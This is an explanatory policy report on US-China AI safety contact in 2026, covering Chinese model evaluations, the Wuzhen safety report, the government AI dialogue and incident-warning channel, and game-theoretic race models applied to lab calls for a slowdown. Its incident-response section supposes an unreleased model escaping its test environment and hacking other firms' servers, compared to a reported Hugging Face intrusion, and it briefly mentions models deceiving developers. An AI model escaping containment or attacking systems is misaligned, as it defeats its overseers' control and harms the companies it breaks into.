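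The evaluators sometimes examine company models. The industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two high-risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One concern was how often people without expert skills could get a model to write complete attack code. The academy's report also refers to risk frameworks from Europe, Britain and leading AI developers, so foreign ideas are reaching Chinese evaluators. If a developer delayed or changed a model because of such a test, that would be a stronger sign of influence.

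Several people at WAIC told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe, because labs with too little computing power use less of it for testing. This may be partly true, since thorough tests of agents require a lot of computing power. But the people making this argument want more chips, and a company with enough computing power to train a frontier model probably has enough to test it for the worst dangers. Publishing a safety framework also takes hardly any computing power.

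### Who took part in the Wuzhen safety report?

In November 2026, the organisers of the Wuzhen Summit published the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The report lists at least 18 Chinese companies as contributors, including Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. It seems to list no American companies; the nearest is the Cloud Security Alliance, a US-based industry body. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft did exhibit products at the summit's technology fair that month, though.

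It is unclear whether the organisers invited American companies to contribute. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also missing from the 18 Chinese companies, which include state-owned telecoms operators and the online arms of state media. The report brought many Chinese companies together with foreign academics, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-led the project, but not the two countries' frontier model developers with each other.

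The report still draws on American ideas. It cites safety documents from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia, and the red lines from the International Dialogues. For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option to shut a system down. These recommendations are closer to the Seoul commitments than anything in AIIA's original text. But the report states that it does not represent the position of any contributor, so Alibaba and Huawei have not promised to follow it.

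The paper also assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by the end of August 2026. About a quarter, or roughly six countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Arrangements for warning other countries and holding joint exercises were similarly rare. The 24 countries were not a representative sample, and the World Internet Conference warns against treating the results as a ranking.

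Experts on both sides keep proposing that the two countries share news of AI incidents, but a government that does not collect reports from its own companies has little to share. Companies' own reporting policies also vary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy of notifying any outside body, although California law already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Chinese developers must report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, but those rules were not designed for models that escape human control.

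### What else could have changed company practice?

Domestic law explains much of the difference between the two countries. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. The European Union's code of practice calls for one too. Chinese law requires security assessments but not a published framework, though Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require one. American companies would therefore have to keep publishing frameworks even if all contact with China ended.

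Anthropic published its framework more than two years before California's requirement took effect, so the law cannot explain how the practice began. Legislators largely required what the leading labs were already doing voluntarily. Something similar could happen in China if regulators adopted the Shanghai framework. The exchanges would deserve some credit if Chinese officials had learned of the idea through them.

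American companies have also had to make large changes to how they release models because the models have become more capable. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The government had already restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos over their hacking abilities. Contact with China does not seem to have caused any of these changes.

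Powerful models also make it harder to measure what the talks achieve. Geopolitechs argues that alarm over Mythos helped bring AI safety back onto the US-China agenda. The same alarm could also lead companies to test more carefully, so talks and better testing could appear together without either causing the other.

Customers may also influence safety practices, though there is less evidence for this. Large businesses often ask suppliers for security certificates, so Chinese labs that increasingly earn their money abroad have a reason to provide them. Few buyers are likely to ask whether a model can design a pathogen, so customer demand probably encourages data protection more than testing for catastrophic risks.

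Many factors shape how companies handle safety, so the effect of these exchanges is easiest to see in institutions. China's safety institutes formed their association partly to give foreign bodies a counterpart, and it would have much less to do without international contact. Chinese evaluators also use foreign tests and cite foreign frameworks, though they could have found these through publications alone. No public record links a framework or release decision at a company in either country to a meeting with the other side.

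Z.ai could provide better evidence. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, which Chinese law does not yet require. If it publishes one before the law changes, with thresholds like those of the other signatories, the Seoul promise would be a more likely cause than Chinese regulation. The case would be stronger if Z.ai also said which foreign frameworks or discussions it drew on.

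## What part do companies play in the US-China government talks on AI?

Companies are not known to take part directly in the US-China government talks on AI. Some executives have travelled with President Trump and attended his dinners for Xi Jinping, but officials do the negotiating. The talks still depend on companies, because AI labs are usually the first to know when one of their models does something dangerous.

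### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, led to no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. As of June 2026, this was the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI, according to Asia Society's briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

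The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US president. The Asia Society mainly blames staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks lacked the technical skill to assess frontier models and had no authority over them. But Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about such talks, and better staff might not have changed that.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue. The White House had published a list of results two days earlier, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but had not formally announced a dialogue. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would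 set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng next met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media.

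Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither limits what companies may build, so the agreement is consistent with Trump's remark.

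### How do the two official texts differ?

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives Washington's account of the talks, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives Beijing's. Their passages on AI are nearly identical.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
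| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said it valued the American term, according to *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026), a news report reposted by ChinaTechNews, but the ministry's own list uses "AI" throughout.

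The two names could cause confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any person. An official who reads "SI incident" in that sense might not report a current model that broke into a company's servers. The governments could avoid this by defining an incident, but neither text does. Berkowitz also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

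Asked whether the US-China dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Did the November round take place?

Bessent set out a more detailed agenda in a speech on 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the warning channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

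Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

Bessent described a more specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. This would go further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions, and neither government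 has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, based on an NBC interview in which Trump said it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but added that he and Xi had not discussed what that meant. "Minimum guardrails" may not be his exact wording, because BigGo's quotations were probably translated out of English and back again. BigGo quotes Trump as saying that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite".

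The two leaders seem to have agreed that some guardrails would be good, but not on any specific ones. The official Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Bessent spoke of human involvement "and other safeguards" in military use, without naming the safeguards, and no White House list of agreed guardrails is known. The White House did publicise Trump's Fox News interview from Shenzhen, in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), but that interview is not a joint statement.

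No separate November round of the dialogue has been publicly confirmed. Either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials might also have met without announcing it immediately. The first meeting of a new US-China trade board took place by video on 13 November, but China's commerce ministry did not confirm it until the 19th. Still, Chinese state media reported the September talks on AI within a day, so a full round in November would probably have been public by early December.

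### Which executives were there?

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, and Tim Cook of Apple went to Beijing with Trump in May. Before the September state dinner, Stan wrote that Huang, Cook and Sam Altman of OpenAI were expected to attend. The article's introduction includes all three men in the May trip, but its main text includes only Huang and Cook. A later Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), confirms that Huang attended both summits. It doesn't mention Cook or Altman, whose attendance at the dinner is likely but unconfirmed.

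Huang had a clear commercial interest, because Nvidia needed Beijing to let in the H200 chips that Washington had approved. But the US trade representative said chip export controls did not come up in Beijing. Apple makes and sells many of its products in China, so Cook had reasons to go that had little to do with AI safety.

Altman's aims are harder to guess, because OpenAI has no mainland Chinese market to protect. OpenAI says it would support an international slowdown, which would need Beijing's help, but there is no evidence that Altman raised it with Xi. US officials were also discussing a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies, but such a meeting would let them advise only their own government.

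None of the three is known to have taken part in the talks. The Chinese account of the New York session names only He, Bessent and Greer. An executive may still influence an official in private, and Bessent said in May that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been "very good partners" to the US government. Companies that help US officials decide what to ask for have some influence on the talks, even if they never meet Chinese officials.

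Personal contact with Chinese leaders has also become riskier for executives, who may now want more officials and lawyers in the room when they meet Chinese contacts.

### Why the channel depends on companies

A government can detect a missile launch with its own satellites, but it has no similar way to see what a model does inside a company's data centre. The company has the activity logs, the unreleased model, most of the safety test results and the people who know how the model normally behaves.

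Companies choose to give the US government some of this information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified review of models' hacking abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Both arrangements are voluntary, and they are better suited to examining a model before release than to reporting an accident outside working hours.

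According to the Asia Society, both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI has the US government's largest group of frontier-model testers, but it cannot stop a model's release. The National Security Agency has more power but less experience testing models for problems other than hacking. In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the authority, while much of the expertise on frontier risks is at institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

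American politics makes it harder for the government to recruit people from the AI labs. The Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Few people outside the labs have tested the most advanced models, so a government that distrusts former lab staff has few experienced candidates.

### What would happen after an incident?

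Suppose a San Francisco lab is testing an unreleased model. On Friday night, the model escapes its test environment and starts breaking into other companies' servers, including those of a cloud provider in Hangzhou. This is close to what happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, except that one of the victims is Chinese. A warning would have to pass through six steps.

1. **The lab notices.** On Saturday an engineer sees network traffic that the test should not produce. The Hangzhou company sees only an unknown intruder, because the logs that identify the model are in San Francisco. In the Hugging Face case, too, it was OpenAI that announced its models were responsible. *Missing: a definition of an incident that both governments accept.*

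2. **The lab tells a government.** California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident shrinks to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. An attack that damages only computers might not qualify, unless, for example, the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The report goes to a state office, which may pass it to Washington but does not have to. The lab could also call CAISI voluntarily. *Missing: a duty to tell one named federal office quickly.*

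3. **Officials judge how serious it is.** CAISI can examine the model, the National Security Agency can study the attack, and the cybersecurity agency CISA can warn American companies. In June the Asia Society found that no agency clearly owned the evaluation of frontier models. *Missing: an office that decides what the government thinks has happened.*

4. **Someone decides to warn China.** Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury is not usually a leading agency on AI. Intelligence officials may want to remove classified details, and the lab's lawyers may worry about trade secrets and lawsuits. *Missing: a person with authority to approve the message, and a minimum list of what it must contain.*

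5. **The message reaches Beijing.** China's foreign and commerce ministries are used to dealing with Washington, but the foreign ministry lacks technical staff and neither can direct the security agencies. *Missing: a named office on the Chinese side, with someone on duty at the weekend.*

6. **China acts on it.** The police ministry regulates companies' network security, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. One of them has to tell the Hangzhou provider which machines to disconnect. The provider's engineers will then have questions that only the American lab can answer, and the lab may fear that a detailed answer would break export rules. *Missing: a way for the two companies to exchange technical details legally and quickly.*

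A warning that took even three days would arrive after much of the damage was done if the model moved as fast as the intruder at Hugging Face, which needed a weekend. The Hangzhou company might do better to call the lab directly, if it knew which one. The two countries' computer emergency teams could also exchange a warning about an ordinary cyberattack without waiting for the new channel.

A named office on each side would not guarantee an answer either. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the AI talks as a fellow at the research group GovAI, recalls the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing, especially if the side receiving the call suspects an attack.

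Similar gaps would hinder a warning from China to the United States. The Asia Society found that Beijing, too, had no body with clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model. A Chinese lab might also hesitate to report an escaped model if it expected Washington to respond with new sanctions.

### How could companies take part?

Kimmel suggests starting with a working group on one or two subjects that both governments care about, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The group would begin by sharing information that takes little effort to provide and take on harder work later. Company engineers could explain which safeguards work and what misuse they have seen.

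To choose subjects, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve topics. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about nearly everything. The survey had only thirteen respondents, most of them Kimmel's contacts, so it is a rough guide at best. But fixing software would suit companies well, because their models find the flaws and their engineers write many of the repairs.

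Sceptics reply that Beijing could use a working group to delay action while giving up little. Kimmel accepts that either side may want to be seen talking without doing anything, and that political crises can end talks on unrelated subjects. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues. Kimmel would leave disputes such as export controls to the economic talks. That may be difficult, because the September session on AI was part of the economic talks.

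Comparing testing methods is the idea with the most official support, since Bessent has said he expects it. An American and a Chinese lab could run the same public test on their own models and share details of their methods, such as how many attempts they gave the model, which tools it could use and whether they had switched off its safeguards. Each of these choices can change the score, so the labs would learn whether their results are comparable, and neither would have to hand over a model.

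Some Chinese researchers argue that this is not enough, because a serious assessment requires access to the system itself. The Asia Society warns that Washington can easily see a request for access as an attempt to get American technology. The tests may also be secret. The June executive order keeps the US government's hacking benchmark classified, so American officials could not show their Chinese counterparts the threshold at which they start to worry. The companies' own published tests are therefore an easier place to start, though sharing more than that carries dangers.

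It is also unclear who would represent each side. CAISI is a government agency, while the China AI Safety and Development Association relies on its member institutes for testing. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List. The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to give a smaller group of these institutes real authority. It also wants the labs and the Frontier Model Forum to have a formal way to advise the two governments. Beijing may resist a role for the Forum because of the Forum's work against distillation.

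Kimmel's simplest proposal is to ask for public comments before the talks. Washington did this in 2026 for the new trade board, inviting views on which tariffs to change. For AI, it could ask which safety efforts will fail without the other country and which industry practices both governments should endorse. Large companies would probably send the longest answers and recommend what they already do. Companies are also unlikely to reveal a weakness in their models in a public letter, so written comments could help set the agenda but would be little use in an emergency.

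## Does contact between rivals make an AI race safer?

Meeting each other may make American and Chinese developers less afraid of losing the race, and so more willing to spend time on safety. But they may also learn that they are nearly tied, and cut back on testing to get ahead. Researchers have built simple mathematical models to work out when each effect is stronger. The models can't predict what Anthropic or DeepSeek will do, but they help explain what the labs, their critics and Beijing disagreed about in 2026, when leading figures at two American labs called for a slowdown.

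### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

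A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing to a rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. The follower has to decide whether to overtake:

- To overtake, it must choose a safety level below the leader's by more than the lead. Overtaking is therefore worth almost (leader's safety − lead).
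- If it stays behind, it gets (1 − enmity) whenever the leader's AI works. Staying behind is therefore worth leader's safety × (1 − enmity).

The follower stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no more than lead ÷ enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. The leader can't raise safety further without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.48 if it stayed behind.

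The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, but the leader is five times as careful when it fears losing less. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The organisers of US-China meetings hope to do much of this.

### Why can more information make a race more dangerous?

A less comfortable result from the same paper is that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 2. In that range, capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

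| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 12% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 10% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is fairly unlikely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. At low enmity, public capabilities can be safer than private ones, as they are here, because a close follower has less reason to fight for first place.

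A summit could change both information and enmity. Suppose two teams at enmity 1 know only their own strength, then meet and reveal everything. If their enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster rises from 33 to 42 per cent. But if the meeting also lowers enmity by more than about a quarter, to below about 0.76, the formulas give a lower risk than before the meeting. Nobody has measured the enmity between real AI companies, so it is hard to say whether any summit has come close to lowering it that much.

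US and Chinese companies already know a lot about each other's released models, because anyone can test them and see that the American lead is small. A conference adds little to that. Showing a rival an unreleased model would be more dangerous by the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, but they also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

The model also leaves out misjudgments of rivals, which matter a great deal in practice. Its teams can work out how careful their rivals will be, but a real lab may wrongly assume that a foreign competitor does no safety work. In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that each side needs to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects leaders without that information to "assume the worst".

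Information about precautions could therefore slow a race even where information about capabilities would speed it up, but the effect depends on what the information shows. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. An American executive who learned that might become less willing to wait.

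### What if the leader can still lose?

In the 2013 model, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so when two states race to build a dangerous military technology, the one that is behind can still win. A parameter called "decisiveness" sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent at a decisiveness of 50.

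This changes the result about information. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners on safety to justify the risk.

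For AI, then, a lot depends on whether a small lead will turn into a lasting one. So far it mostly hasn't, since competitors have often caught up with a new model within months. That could change if AI systems take over building their successors, because the leader's advantage might then grow by itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar shift in the race for the atomic bomb. Scientists openly published important results on nuclear fission while a bomb still seemed distant, but American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940. Openness between US and Chinese labs may likewise be safer early in the race than later.

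The paper warns that hype can make a race more dangerous by convincing people that the race is more decisive than it is. Its example, in 2023, was talk of imminent human-level AI, which it contrasted with expert forecasts that such progress was decades away. That example is much less convincing now, but the warning could still apply to a company that exaggerates what its next model can do.

The paper's historical cases show how such a claim can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet Union might have avoided this by giving credible figures. But a public demonstration could also speed up a race. After the Soviet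 Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile, so the paper uses much the same technology as an example of both secrecy and openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, every state invests less in safety, because it bears only part of the harm from its own mistakes. This version fits AI better, since a model can escape during a test whether or not its developer is ahead. A safety agreement that covered only the leading American labs would miss some of that risk.

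### Why careful companies may still race

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, focuses on companies rather than states. It argues that AI developers face a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them took proper precautions, but each expects to do better by cutting its own. The paper treats this problem as a pessimistic scenario and accepts that going first may not be much of an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research.

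They list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. An example with invented payoffs shows how these work together. Two companies must each decide whether to spend two months testing a model.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
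|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company skips testing** | 3 | 2 |

Testing is the better choice only if the company thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will test as well. If the payoff from testing alone rises from 0 to 1, a chance of just over one half is enough. But if a company that skips testing while its rival tests gets 5 instead of 3, it will skip no matter how much it trusts its rival. A series of friendly dinners might raise trust from 50 to 70 per cent, which would be enough to make the company test in the first case but not in the last.

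Contact between rivals may need help from regulators and customers to make an AI race safer. Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also race to market but don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and buyers make unsafe products expensive. Those pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily tell how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. No single regulator covers both American and Chinese developers, although both must satisfy the same authorities when they sell in the same third country.

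Companies can cooperate by agreeing to run the same minimum tests and still compete over price, speed and customers. However, antitrust law may forbid them to agree to slow down.

### Where the theory fits badly

Governments influence the decisions of real AI companies, whereas the teams in the 2013 model decide alone. The US government can delay a release or block a chip sale, and the Chinese government can stop an engineer from travelling. A Chinese developer might decide after a safety workshop that it should slow down, then find that its government wants faster progress. A government can also impose precautions that no company would adopt by itself.

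Investors also limit what a company can do. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for slower progress. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. In the model's terms, investors make losing worse for a company, and meeting a Chinese competitor won't change that.

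The idea of a single prize is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a permanent contest to stay ahead. Chinese developers already earn money from models that are slightly behind the best but much cheaper. If second place pays well, a follower has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader. But a race without an end also gives companies a reason to rush every new model, so they will be tempted many more times to break a promise to be careful.

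The most important assumption for US-China contact is that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Thorbecke argues that American labs cite China as the reason they must race, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Suppose the leading American lab is 0.05 ahead of an American rival whose enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese rival whose enmity is 1. Competition with the American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1, while competition with the Chinese rival alone would allow 0.2. Perfect relations with China would leave the leader's safety at 0.1, because that limit comes from the American rival.

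More competitors also raise the risk of disaster in most versions of the model, and better relations between two countries do not reduce the number of companies in either. With an enmity of 1 and everyone's capabilities public, having five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster from the 42 per cent in the earlier table to 67 per cent.

### What did OpenAI and Anthropic say about slowing down?

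The labs' public statements in 2026 are a rough test of these ideas. In June, according to Thorbecke, Anthropic said slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce.

OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September, calling in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards and international coordination as AI begins to drive its own development (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had common safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, quotes his promise that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But Pachocki thought that one company's restraint would not be enough.

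The main argument OpenAI's head of research gives for continuing to build smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI systems. That applies as much to an American competitor's model as to a Chinese one. OpenAI has offered to support a verified slowdown with Chinese companies, but it has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying its models. It was also still moving quickly when his essay appeared, reporting that day that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

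China is much more central to Anthropic's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), appeared six days after Pachocki's essay and proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops AI, responded favourably.

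Amodei wanted all this to happen without the United States losing its lead. In the essay, he urged Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. Anthropic had similarly argued in an earlier policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

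In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supported talks with China on safety and welcomed the two governments' plan for an incident hotline, but wanted to keep the export controls. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In December, Amodei sounded slightly more open to a pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted it would last.

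The race model gives this combination of talks and chip controls some support, because a leader with a bigger lead can be more careful. Anthropic's delay looks like a small example of a leading company giving up part of its lead for safety, though one delay is little evidence. But the controls may also make China more hostile. In the model, a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 allow a safety level of 0.2. If chip controls double the lead, safety rises to 0.4, but if they also double enmity, safety falls back to where it started. Supporters and critics of Amodei's plan partly disagree about whether the controls would increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

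They also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the loser would really be in danger. Talks may soften a rivalry but can't do much about a real danger. Amodei believes a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. If he is right, the labs have overestimated what they would lose by being more careful.

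### How did China respond?

Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The ministry treated the essay almost as if it were official US policy, although Amodei does not speak for the government. The state newspaper Global Times also collected criticism from three Chinese researchers. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

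None of the three speaks for a major Chinese AI developer, and a public reply from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai is hard to find. The closest thing to one came a year earlier, when Z.ai's chief executive signed the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Developers may prefer to stay quiet because their government has already ruled on the subject, so their silence is weak evidence of their views.

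A Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay explains why a company that is behind might refuse to slow down. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), which the business site republished from a social media account, calls the proposal an asymmetric brake because a company that is behind never catches up if everyone slows down together. The article also argues that outside audits and compulsory standards would turn the current ranking into law. It says China should treat safety as a skill to master, not as a reason to slow down.

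Some American critics think a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026) makes that case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. This complaint and the opposite one, that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, could both be right about different versions of the plan. A slowdown that only American companies observe would help Chinese companies catch up, while one that everyone observes would keep the Americans ahead.

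The race model shows how much the Chinese objection depends on enmity. A follower at enmity 1 gets nothing from a leader's success, so losing a safe race is worth no more to it than a disaster. At enmity 0.2, losing a perfectly safe race is worth 0.8 to the follower, which gives it a good reason to cooperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a different model and reaches a related conclusion, that a follower holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the follower is not very capable. Chinese developers are very capable, so their restraint would depend mostly on how hostile relations are.

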